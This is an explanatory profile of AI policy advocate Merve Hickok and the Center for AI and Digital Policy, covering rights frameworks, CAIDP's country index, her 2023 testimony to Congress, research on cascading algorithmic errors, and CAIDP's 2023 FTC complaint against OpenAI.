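# Merve Hickok's role and public positions at the Center for AI and Digital Policy

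## Hickok, the Center and the rights frameworks they work from

Merve Hickok is president and policy director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington nonprofit that trains AI policy advocates, rates countries' AI policies and presses governments for binding rules. She also founded AIethicist.org, a website and consulting business, and lectures on data ethics at the University of Michigan. Much of her public work concerns automated decision systems, software that makes or shapes decisions about people in areas such as hiring, credit, housing and benefits. More recently it has also covered generative AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which produce text, images, audio or video. Hickok signs many CAIDP texts jointly with Marc Rotenberg, the lawyer who founded the organisation, so her own views need to be distinguished from CAIDP's.

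### From recruitment software to AI policy

Hickok came to the subject through her work at Bank of America Merrill Lynch, where she led recruitment technology across Latin America, Canada, Europe, Africa, the Middle East and Asia. In the interview *AI governance is a function of trust*, she recalls talking in the early 2010s about algorithmic bias in hiring, meaning systematic errors in a system's outputs that disadvantage a group of people. She reasoned that if biased data and flawed design decisions could distort the choice of job candidates, they could distort other decisions too. She left the bank and set up AIethicist.org.

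The site grew out of a reading list. In House of Ethics' 2021 *An interview with… Merve HICKOK*, she says she struggled to tell objective AI research from promotional work and noticed that technical papers intimidated newcomers. She curated a list for them, updated it monthly, and added her own articles, podcasts and webinars. Her accounts don't give a founding year, but the site was running by 2021. On the commercial side, the University of Michigan School of Information's *Merve Hickok* lists advice to senior executives, and training for public and private organisations on responsible AI development, due diligence and governance. Hickok therefore has a business interest in companies spending on AI governance, as well as a post at a nonprofit that campaigns for rules.

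Hickok's title at CAIDP has changed several times. GRC World Forums' *Merve Hickok* (2021) lists her as a senior researcher in November 2021. CAIDP called her chair and research director in the witness biography for her March 2023 testimony to Congress. A month later, University of Michigan School of Information's *Merve Hickok* (2023) listed her as president and research director, and CAIDP's *Fall 2024 Research Group* still used that title. She was president and policy director by the time of CAIDP's *Fall 2025 Research Group*, and still holds that title in 2026.

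Hickok says in *AI governance is a function of trust* that she co-founded CAIDP. The organisation names only Rotenberg as founder, as in its *Spring 2026 Research Group*. The host of Carnegie Council's podcast *Ways to Influence AI Policy and Governance* (2023) likewise introduced Rotenberg as founder and Hickok as president. Hickok's 2021 listing as a senior researcher also fits CAIDP's version better. The difference may reflect different definitions of founding, since CAIDP began in 2020 but gained its tax-exempt status only in December 2021, when Hickok was already working there.

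Rotenberg runs the organisation as executive director. Hickok directs its Policy Group, whose teams follow the Council of Europe, the European Union, the G7 and G20, the OECD and the United Nations. Christabel Randolph, the associate director, coordinates a separate group on US law, and April Yoder edits the country index. A CAIDP filing or a country's score may therefore not be Hickok's own work.

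### Education, advice and advocacy

Hickok told Carnegie Council that CAIDP's activities fall under research and education, advice, and advocacy. The education consists mainly of AI policy clinics, free semester-long courses that take about six hours a week. Participants attend an online lecture on Mondays and a small-group discussion on Fridays. They also research national AI policies for the country index, take a 50-question test and sign a statement of professional ethics.

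CAIDP's *AI Policy Clinics* reports 1,407 graduates by January 2026, up from 33 four years earlier, with 130 countries represented. CAIDP celebrated over 300 more graduates in spring 2026. It accepted every applicant to the first cohorts, but by July 2025 the acceptance rate was 34%, and UMass (2025) reported more than 1,500 applications for 400 places. These numbers show demand for the course, but they are weaker evidence of influence because CAIDP does not count how many graduates went on to work in AI policy. The nearest figure it publishes is 62 completed externships.

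CAIDP advises governments and international bodies. Hickok took part in the Council of Europe's treaty negotiations through CAIDP's official observer seat. In 2025 CAIDP sent statements to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, the G7 and the Dutch data protection authority, among others. Its advocacy is more adversarial than its advice. For example, it filed a complaint about OpenAI with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2023, and in a July 2026 brief it and other experts asked a court to support a California law on the transparency of training data.

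Hickok described CAIDP's work on the EU AI Act, the European Union's comprehensive AI law, as both advice and advocacy, aimed at shifting the draft's focus from product safety towards the protection of rights. Individuals and charitable foundations fund CAIDP, which names the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Omidyar Network and Craig Newmark Philanthropies among its donors.

### The four frameworks

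Hickok argues from rights frameworks, which are published principles or rules, legally binding or not, on what people can expect when AI affects them. Only one of the four that matter most here was written as law.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. A month later the G20 endorsed principles based on them. According to Aaronson's (2022) summary, AI systems should respect human rights and privacy and be fair, transparent, explainable, robust, secure and safe, and the people and organisations behind them should remain accountable. OECD (2024) lists ten principles, none of them binding, of which five are recommendations to governments. Rotenberg, who worked on the draft as an expert, told Carnegie Council that the result was more limited than the problem required because the drafters were reluctant to prohibit particular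 AI technologies.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 countries backed in 2021, goes further. It opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance and asks governments to assess the ethical impact of AI systems. It has no legal force either. To support it, UNESCO uses a Readiness Assessment Methodology to review a country's legal, social, economic and technical preparation for AI. *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) names 15 countries that had completed this assessment. They include Cuba and Saudi Arabia, so completing it is poor evidence that a government respects rights. In 2023 Hickok welcomed the United States' return to UNESCO and said the test would be whether Washington implemented the Recommendation. In July 2025 the State Department announced that the country would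 leave again at the end of 2026.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It has five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to the automated system. Despite its name, the Blueprint created no rights and describes itself as non-binding. President Trump therefore had no legal provisions in it to repeal, but he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and no federal programme now supports the Blueprint.

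The remaining framework is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Governments that join the convention must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must provide remedies for harm. The duties are firmest for public authorities. For private companies, each government may apply the convention's obligations directly or take other suitable measures. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway chose direct application, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

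The convention is not yet in force. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* states that it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026. Of these, only the European Union has ratified, and the Council of Europe (2026) received its ratification on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified.

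CAIDP's own figures are much higher. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) reported that 41 countries had endorsed the treaty, and Rotenberg's *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (2026) gave 45 signatories. Both totals match the register almost exactly if the EU's single signature is replaced with its 27 member states. In April 2025, for example, there were 14 other signatories, which brings the total to 41. This way of counting is defensible because treaties the EU concludes bind its members under EU law, but it makes support look broader than the list of governments that signed for themselves. Yoder and Randolph also wrote, incorrectly, in May 2025 that the treaty had gone into force.

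### How the index scores a country

CAIDP rates countries against these texts in its annual AI and Democratic Values Index (AIDV Index). The first edition, in 2021, covered 30 countries. The 2026 edition, which CAIDP presented in April at its *AI and Democratic Values Roundtable* (2026), covers 90 and has 1,739 pages. Rotenberg's presentation lists twelve metrics, which fall into three groups.

| What the metric checks | Metrics in the 2026 edition |
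| --- | --- |
| Endorsement | OECD AI Principles; Universal Declaration of Human Rights; Council of Europe treaty; international privacy guidance on AI |
| Implementation | OECD AI Principles; Universal Declaration of Human Rights; UNESCO Recommendation |
| Process and institutions | Public participation in AI policy (listed twice, probably by mistake); accessible policy documents; an independent AI agency; algorithmic transparency |

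For each country in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, researchers answer each question yes, partially or no. Scores in the first edition ranged from 2.5 for Kazakhstan to 10.5 for Germany (Rotenberg, 2021, *Digital Humanism Lecture*). These scores fit a rule of one point for a yes and half a point for a partial answer. CAIDP then sorts the countries into five tiers.

Canada is in Tier I in 2026, together with Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Rotenberg credits its privacy law, an active privacy commissioner, a directive on automated decisions in government, and its signing of the Council of Europe treaty. He also credits the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, though he acknowledges elsewhere in the same presentation that the bill failed in Parliament. CAIDP advises Canada to enact the bill, ratify the treaty and secure independent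 oversight of AI systems, none of which it had done when it was placed in Tier I.

The United States is in Tier III. Rotenberg calls this a significant downgrade and attributes it to the Trump administration's retreat from international commitments. But the country was also in Tier III in the first edition, because its policy process was opaque and it had no privacy law. The same tier can therefore cover very different situations. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, suggests that lawmaking by individual states may be supporting the current rating.

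Hickok told Carnegie Council that the top-ranked countries carry out their commitments, while lower-ranked governments may endorse human rights and still run mass surveillance or predictive policing. The metrics support only part of this. Four give credit for endorsement alone, and the process metrics record whether a procedure or institution exists. None counts wrongful decisions, successful appeals or people compensated.

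Even the implementation metrics are indirect. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2023) gave Canada, France, Japan and Korea top marks for implementing the OECD principles because it considered them central to developing and implementing the framework. For the Universal Declaration, it followed the think tank Freedom House, which classes countries as free, partly free or not free. Those ratings do measure an outcome, but it is political freedom in general, and a free country can still run a discriminatory benefits system.

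Reviewers of that edition asked for more detail on human rights and more coverage of immigration and criminal justice. The editors accepted the criticism and promised to address those topics in the next edition. Wendell Wallach, the Carnegie Council host, worried that an index built on "democratic values" might not be accepted as universal. Rotenberg answered that the method works for democracies and non-democracies, since CAIDP marks democracies down when they make policy in secret and gives non-democracies credit for legal safeguards.

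Another difficulty is that CAIDP campaigns for the Council of Europe treaty and also awards countries points for endorsing it. In April 2026 it gave an award to the Council's secretary general, Alain Berset, and a month later Rotenberg quoted Berset's praise for the index. These difficulties do not make the country reports inaccurate, and readers can check the reports through their thousands of footnotes. The ratings are best read as a record of formal commitments and institutions, compiled by an organisation that wants countries to adopt more of them.

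The Global Center on AI Governance agrees with CAIDP at least on the gap between promise and practice. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* compares 135 countries in a rival index and finds that laws, strategies and commitments are spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement needed to protect rights.

### Binding rights or voluntary principles

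Hickok wants law because the harm is so broad. "AI systems can undermine every single human right we have globally agreed on," she told the University of Michigan School of Information in 2023. Her argument starts with the areas of employment, criminal justice, healthcare, housing, credit and education, where organisations use automated decision systems. A person refused by such a system may lose a job, a home or the presumption of innocence, often without knowing that software was involved. People also tend to treat the output as fact. In the House of Ethics interview, she warned that this can trap marginalised groups in loops in which a low credit score or a police prediction produces the conditions that justify the next one.

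Hickok's mortgage example shows well how a model can repeat past discrimination without anyone intending it. Decades of housing discrimination pushed down the recorded value of homes in Black neighbourhoods, and a model trained on those records can learn the lower values and apply them to today's owners. Her other example, a car insurer that charges women more because its system associates them with higher risk, is weaker. She offers no data for it, and insurers priced by sex long before they used AI.

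The word "every" also makes the claim harder to support. But because the claim is about what AI can do, it requires only a plausible way for AI to violate each right, and such ways are easy to identify for privacy, expression, association and equal treatment. The claim doesn't address whether these violations are common, or worse than those human officials commit. A sceptic could accept the claim and still ask why new binding rules are the remedy.

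One argument for voluntary principles is that they can spread faster and reach more countries than a treaty. UNESCO's Recommendation has the support of 193 countries, while the treaty has one ratification two years after it opened for signature. Voluntary principles can also lead to binding laws later. Rotenberg himself says the OECD's non-binding Privacy Guidelines of 1980 became the foundation of many national privacy laws.

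Technical standards have a different advantage, which is precision. A right to equal treatment does not specify which errors an engineer should equalise, but the engineer has to choose. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a score that predicts imperfectly cannot mean the same probability of repayment in both groups and also produce equal rates of false approvals and false refusals. A standard can specify a measure and a test, and experts can revise it without waiting for a legislature.

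Hickok accepts a good deal of this. According to ForHumanity's *Merve Hickok*, she has served on working groups on AI ethics at the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes standards. She told House of Ethics that law and compliance alone are not enough, because ethics is needed to challenge the law as societies change. She objects to relying on goodwill when it is expensive, because business models sometimes clash with human rights and there are limits to what companies, and even governments, will commit to if left to themselves. The choice between error rates supports her objection, since it decides who is harmed by a system's mistakes, and a standards committee has no mandate from those people.

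The record of the frameworks supports her on one point. According to both indexes, governments have endorsed principles far more readily than they have acted on them. The record also shows the limits of her remedy, because a binding treaty protects nobody if too few states ratify it. In *AI governance is a function of trust* she argues for something narrower than sweeping new law. She says that existing rules on discrimination, product safety and deceptive practices already apply to AI, and that legislators should be "surgical and precise" about gaps such as deepfakes, transparency and human oversight.

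## The March 2023 testimony to Congress

On 8 March 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hickok argued for AI legislation before the US House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. The subcommittee had chosen AI for its first hearing of the new Congress, and the hearing's title included the question "Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?" The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023), lists four witnesses. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness. Aleksander Mądry directed a machine learning centre at MIT, and Scott Crowder was a vice president in IBM's quantum computing business. The committee listed Hickok as the minority witness, meaning the Democrats had invited her.

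Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, called for "a clear legal framework to hold companies accountable" in her opening statement, then disclosed that ChatGPT had written it.

### Why Hickok answered "no"

Hickok told the subcommittee that the country wasn't ready because it lacked guardrails, laws, public education and expertise in government. *Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Hickok, 2023), her written statement, gives her reasoning in more detail. She repeated her usual argument about biased decisions on jobs, credit and housing, and added that often neither the person refused nor the company using the software knows the basis for the result, so nobody is well placed to correct it. She also wrote that governments had agreed on what trustworthy AI requires, in the OECD Principles and elsewhere, but that the United States had been slow to put the safeguards into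 practice.

Finally, she argued that because AI can amplify risk "to a catastrophic scale", "waiting until harms emerge may be too late". In a footnote, she cited a letter that she and Rotenberg had published in the *New York Times* two days earlier, which adds no independent evidence. Most of the harms she listed, such as a wrongful refusal of credit, fall on individuals and are not catastrophes in the usual sense. The argument for early action is still reasonable in those cases, because a person who never learns that software was involved cannot complain, and the harm may go unnoticed for years.

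Hickok also argued that AI policy should have support from both parties. President Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 had called for AI that was lawful, accurate, transparent, accountable and respectful of civil rights. President Biden had asked for bipartisan legislation on similar principles, and his White House had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The two administrations used much the same vocabulary, but Trump's order covered federal agencies' own use of AI, so it was poor evidence that Republicans would vote for rules on private companies.

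Members of both parties agreed with her that the country was not ready. CAIDP later quoted Mace's closing remark that "we" were not ready and a remark by Gerry Connolly, the senior Democrat, about the need for guidelines. Neither had promised a bill, and Connolly had said earlier in the hearing that, given Congress's record on social media, he "wouldn't bet the farm" on rapid federal regulation.

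### How well the evidence holds up

Hickok told the subcommittee that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI making important decisions about them. The Pew Research Center survey she cited only partly supports this. About twice as many people were more concerned (37%) as were more excited (18%), but the largest group (45%) was equally concerned and excited, a finding she quoted in her footnote. Opinion has since moved towards her description. In Pew's June 2025 survey, half of adults were more concerned than excited and only 10% were more excited.

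The written statement gives no sources for its main list of harms, but two of the examples resemble well-known cases. One is "health algorithms with inaccurate predictions" for Black and brown people. The leading study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), examined software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their treatment costs. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. The bias arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so low cost did not mean good health. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The harm was therefore large, but "inaccurate predictions" misdescribes its cause, and the study compared only Black and white patients.

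The credit example is weaker. Hickok wrote that women had received lower credit than men with exactly the same assets, which matches the complaints about Apple's credit card in 2019. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated, using data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021, two years before Hickok testified, it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their finances can have different credit histories, and lenders may take those into account. The department did criticise poor customer service and a lack of transparency, so the case supports Hickok's complaint about opaque decisions much better than her claim about bias.

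### When one error feeds the next

Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, asked Hickok how Congress could address racial bias in AI and protect civil liberties. She warned that if public and private services adopt AI without guardrails, their systems will eventually be connected. An erroneous decision by one system would then become an input to another, and together the systems would "completely lock people out of resources and opportunities".

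An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 1,000 people who deserve a loan, a flat and a job apply for all three, in that order. In the first case, each provider's software wrongly refuses 10% of them, and the errors are independent. In the second, the lender's software still wrongly refuses 10%, but the landlord's software uses the lender's decision and the employer's software uses the landlord's. Each of these two systems wrongly refuses half of the people the previous system refused and 10% of everyone else.

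| Illustrative result per 1,000 people | Independent errors | Linked errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one wrongful refusal | 271 | 271 |
| Wrongly refused all three | 1 | 25 |
| Total wrongful refusals | 300 | 396 |

Linking the systems concentrates the errors without increasing the number of people who suffer one, because all 96 extra refusals fall on people whom an earlier system has already refused. A regulator who tested each system separately could miss this, since the later systems would seem only somewhat less accurate than before. But "completely" is too strong for this example, because 75 of the 100 people whom the lender wrongly refuses still get a flat, a job or both. People would be almost totally locked out only if later systems treated an earlier refusal as almost decisive and people had no effective way to correct it.

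Credit scores are the clearest real case. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) uses the term "cascading algorithmic bias" for discrimination that passes from one score into later systems. A score that reflects redlining, the old practice of denying loans to Black neighbourhoods, may enter hiring, insurance and housing decisions. One legal complaint alleges that a tenant screening system improperly assessed people with housing vouchers, even though a voucher guarantees the landlord's monthly rent. Hickok's mechanism therefore exists, but the paper reports that researchers lack methods for measuring cascades, so nobody knows how many people it affects or how badly.

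Researchers have better data on a different mechanism, in which many organisations depend on the same supplier. Mądry's (2023) *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* gives the example of a large base model with a flaw that biases it against graduates of one high school. Every hiring tool built on that model could inherit the flaw, and the graduates would struggle to find work anywhere. In this example one error reaches many employers at once, while in Hickok's it passes from one decision to the next. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws the same distinction, between "systemic exclusion" by several decision-makers and "patterned inequality", in which one allocation affects a person's chances of receiving the next.

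*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied the shared-supplier problem with real decisions. It used records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all of which went through pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants with online games. The company's models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers were unlikely to consider those further. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any, as were 4% of those who applied for ten.

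If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, only about 3% would fail at all four positions, and about two in 10,000 at all ten. This is rough, but the researchers' baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate, was also well below the real figures. They then looked at an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, most of which probably didn't share a supplier. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to what chance would produce. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured calls from employers, but it suggests that the common supplier contributed to the pattern.

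The study also shows the limits of the lockout claim. When the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52. But in a simulation, applicants needed to submit 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The study did not test whether the rejections were mistakes, so some people may have been rejected repeatedly because they were unsuited to that kind of work.

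The study comes closer to Hickok's argument where it reports that Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so a single bad session could affect every application in that period. The study also qualifies her statement to Congress that "we also cannot replicate the decisions". Pymetrics could rerun its models exactly, and the researchers could study the results because the company had agreed to cooperate. The obstacle with systems of this kind is access, which a law can require companies to provide.

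The results also bear on Gomez's original question. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended racial groups at similar enough rates to pass the usual American test for discrimination, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model. These results are good evidence for the kind of disclosure rules Hickok wanted, provided the rules require results for each job, because an overall average can hide the problem.

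*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) offers the strongest reply to worries about a shared supplier. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use a single algorithm or 90 different ones. The choice of system changes which ten people are left out. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when every decision depends on one algorithm.

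Their argument is persuasive when the number of jobs is fixed, but it is weaker against Hickok's, which is about the same person losing a loan, a home and a job. Ten people who each miss one opportunity are usually better off than one person who misses ten, even though the total is the same. The number of loans also isn't fixed in the same way, because a lender can approve another borrower who meets its standard.

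Using several suppliers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different language models tend to make the same mistakes, so they may screen out the same applicants.

### Schmidt and Mądry on when to regulate

Schmidt wanted innovation to come first. He told Mace that American scientists, companies and government funding would "invent this future" and that lawmakers could then "work on the edges where you have misuse". He said that Europe would lead in regulation "and, therefore, not lead in anything else", and he considered competition with China a national emergency.

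There is a serious argument for this. As Schmidt pointed out, Congress can't pass a law to change what companies build in China. If regulation slowed American firms enough for Chinese systems to dominate, Congress would have less influence over the AI people use. Early rules can also target the wrong uses, because nobody yet knows which ones will matter.

But "the edges" poorly describes where Hickok's examples occur, since the hospitals in the 2019 health study and the employers in the pymetrics data were using their software as intended. Her written statement also gives a reason to doubt the trade-off between rules and leadership, since China was pursuing what she called an "aggressive regulatory strategy" while aiming to lead the world in AI by 2030.

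Schmidt supported some rules. In his *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2023), he acknowledged that AI could worsen bias, inequality and unfairness, and said that online platforms should establish where content came from, know who their users are, and publish and take responsibility for the algorithms that select and promote content. The document also contains a longer call for "appropriate regulation and oversight", but Schmidt explains that ChatGPT wrote that part in imitation of him.

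Mądry's position was closer to Hickok's. He called regulation "a very important tool" and said that government could not leave AI to large technology companies. He also warned against "premature regulation" and said that even hurried rules might not keep up with the technology. He thought government should start by asking companies what they are building, what their algorithms are meant to achieve and how anyone will know whether they have succeeded. Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech* reported that he had implored Congress to set boundaries quickly, which leaves out his warning against premature regulation.

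Mądry and Hickok disagree mostly about what should come first, and they disagree less than it seems. A company can decline to answer a question unless the law requires an answer, so Mądry's first step may itself need legislation. A law that required disclosure without yet prescribing how systems must work would meet his concern and much of her request for transparency.

Mądry also raised two problems that Hickok's testimony does not resolve. She wanted to trace a wrongful decision to an organisation and hold that organisation liable. Mądry asked which organisation that should be when an employer buys a hiring tool from a company that built it on another company's model. His second point was that a duty to explain decisions may achieve little if the organisation asks a chatbot for its reasons, because a fluent answer may not describe how the system reached its result.

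Crowder said less about regulation. He recommended that companies appoint a senior AI ethics official and set up an ethics board, as IBM had done. These measures can help a careful company, but they don't give applicants a right to challenge a decision.

### What became of the requests

Hickok's written and spoken requests overlapped. The proposal for a new agency was only in the written statement, and the requests for more AI expertise and wider research capacity were only in the spoken one.

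| Request | Where she made it | Position by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More hearings, including people AI had harmed | Both | More hearings, mostly with officials and specialists |
| Budget office rules for federal agencies' use of AI | Both | Rules since 2024, with a new version in 2025 |
| Laws on algorithmic transparency and bias | Written; spoken only as a general call to legislate | No general federal law |
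| A new federal agency for AI | Written | No agency |
| AI expertise in government and the wider workforce | Spoken | Federal recruitment schemes under both presidents |
| Research capacity beyond a few companies and universities | Spoken | A national pilot since 2024 |

The subcommittee returned to the subject in September with a hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2023). It heard from officials, including the chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security. Hickok had asked Congress to hear from people whom facial recognition had misidentified, or who had wrongly lost credit or jobs. The later hearings relied largely on policy and technical specialists instead. For example, the committee heard from Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, in *White House Policy on AI* (2023) and from the security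 expert Bruce Schneier in *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The parties also agreed on less than Hickok had hoped. The day after her testimony, the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority called for guardrails in its summary, *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), but warned that government "overreach and inaction" could stifle innovation. A year later, the same subcommittee held a hearing called *White House Overreach on AI* (2024).

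Hickok took her proposal for an agency from Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a computer science degree. Lieu (2023), in *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, argued that Congress could not write a separate law for each use of AI, since a single bill on police facial recognition had taken his office more than two years. He argued that an agency would have experts, act faster and be able to reverse its mistakes. But he thought Congress would reject a new agency if he proposed one immediately, so he planned to start with a commission to recommend how to design it. Hickok mentioned the agency but not the commission. Lieu and his co-sponsors introduced the commission bill in June 2023, but Congress did not pass it.

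Congress has acted on one of the harms Hickok warned about in her written statement, the use of deepfakes to harass, silence and blackmail women. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Large majorities of both parties voted for it, which suggests that they can agree to act against a specific and visible abuse. The act does not help people wrongly refused by hiring or credit systems.

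The research and staffing requests made some progress without new laws. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, giving academics access to computing power and data. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI started a government drive to hire specialists. Trump's administration revoked that order and later announced its own recruitment scheme, the US Tech Force, in December 2025.

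Connolly sent Hickok further questions in writing after the hearing. The printed record lists them in its index but doesn't include the questions or any answers from her, so her public testimony to the subcommittee consists of her written statement and her spoken remarks at the hearing.

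## Holding AI companies accountable under existing and new law

Twelve days after Hickok told Congress that the country needed new AI laws, she and Rotenberg announced that CAIDP would ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to block new commercial versions of OpenAI's GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. They based the planned request on an existing law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

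### What Section 5 prohibits

*In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), the CAIDP complaint that followed, sets out the legal tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. A company can also break the rule by making a claim without a reasonable basis. For example, if a firm sold hiring software as free of bias without testing it, the claim could be deceptive even if the software later turned out to be fair.

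Unfairness has a separate test. The practice must have done consumers serious harm, or be likely to, and they must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. The harm must also not be outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

To force a product off the market, the FTC has to find "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, which usually takes an investigation, and then bring an administrative or court case.

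### A pause before control is lost

Hickok and Rotenberg signed their open letter on 20 March 2023, within a week of GPT-4's release. The text is in CAIDP's *In the Matter of OPEN AI (Federal Trade Commission 2023)* (2023). They wrote that generative AI systems fabricate information and produce results that nobody can replicate. They also objected that OpenAI had disclosed little about GPT-4's training data and had released the model without an independent impact assessment (a documented review of likely harms). They wanted the FTC to "hit the pause button" so that laws and institutions could catch up "before we lose control".

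Some of what they wanted was beyond the FTC's power, including laws on algorithmic transparency and bias. They also called for a national commission to assess AI's effects on American society, a request Hickok had not made in her testimony.

In the letter, Hickok and Rotenberg overstated what GPT-4 could do, writing that it could carry out mass surveillance by taking in images and linking them to identities. Ten days later, CAIDP acknowledged in the complaint that OpenAI had reportedly suspended the release of the image feature.

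The case for a pause doesn't depend on that claim. OpenAI had warned that new abilities often emerge in more powerful models, so a company may not know in advance what harm a product can do. Withdrawing the product becomes much harder once people and institutions depend on it. OpenAI had also asked expert forecasters how releasing GPT-4 might speed up the race between AI companies, and they predicted that delaying it by another six months would reduce that effect.

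On 29 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published its own call for a pause, which Rotenberg signed. CAIDP described this as "precisely the focus" of its complaint. However, the institute wanted every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while CAIDP wanted one company to stop commercial releases until it met certain conditions.

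### The complaint against OpenAI

CAIDP filed its 46-page complaint on 30 March 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg signed it with four CAIDP researchers, so it is a joint text.

CAIDP took its standard from the FTC's advice to businesses. In 2020 the director of the agency's consumer protection bureau wrote that companies' use of AI should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound" and should encourage accountability. A year later the FTC advised companies to test algorithms for discrimination before and after putting them into use, and to consider publishing independent audits. CAIDP argued that GPT-4 met none of the 2020 requirements.

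Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. Its published System Card, a report on GPT-4's risks and safety testing, warned of "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations" and of the model's ability to help with some steps of a cyberattack. OpenAI also described its safeguards as limited and "brittle". CAIDP concluded that the company had released the model fully aware of the risks, and that it could not escape responsibility by telling business customers to display disclaimers.

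OpenAI could hardly dispute its own report, but published warnings that help prove a company knew of a danger also make it harder to prove that the company hid it. The law firm O'Melveny's memo *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023) points out that CAIDP accused OpenAI of a lack of transparency while quoting extensively from two of its reports. CAIDP's best reply is that few ordinary users read a System Card. Even so, companies may publish less about risks if regulators treat such disclosures as admissions.

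The allegations fit Section 5 unevenly.

| Allegation | Main evidence | Fit with Section 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy failures | A fault showed users other people's chat histories | Good: consumers had already lost some privacy |
| Misleading test results | Two researchers suspected that GPT-4 had trained on some test questions | Good, if OpenAI had no reasonable basis for its performance claims |
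| Bias | OpenAI's own warning about stereotypes | Partial: a risk, but no identified injury |
| False answers | OpenAI's warning that GPT-4 could make up facts convincingly | Partial: OpenAI would also have to mislead users about accuracy |
| Danger to children | Harmful advice from My AI, Snapchat's chatbot | Indirect: another company's product |
| Help for criminals | Warnings from Europol and OpenAI about fraud and malware | Indirect: criminals cause the injury, often to people who are not customers |
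| Secrecy about training | OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and methods | Weak: Section 5 contains no general duty to disclose these |

CAIDP argued that the FTC should treat false answers as "deception", citing a DeepMind paper that used the word for any model output that causes a false belief. But the legal test concerns what a company does or tells consumers. A wrong answer about history is not in itself a false claim by OpenAI about its product, although advertising the product as reliable might be.

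Several other examples, such as a 2020 study of extremist text from GPT-3, involved older models. This is understandable because GPT-4 was about two weeks old, but it left CAIDP with little evidence of actual injury from the product it wanted to stop.

CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, find that the release of GPT-4 violated Section 5, and halt further commercial deployment of GPT. It also wanted independent assessments before future releases and throughout a model's use, a public system for reporting incidents, and baseline rules for the whole generative AI market. The scope of the requested halt was unclear. The open letter referred to new versions of GPT, but CAIDP's press release called for OpenAI to suspend further sales of large language models such as GPT-4, which could have covered a product already on the market.

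### Objections to the complaint

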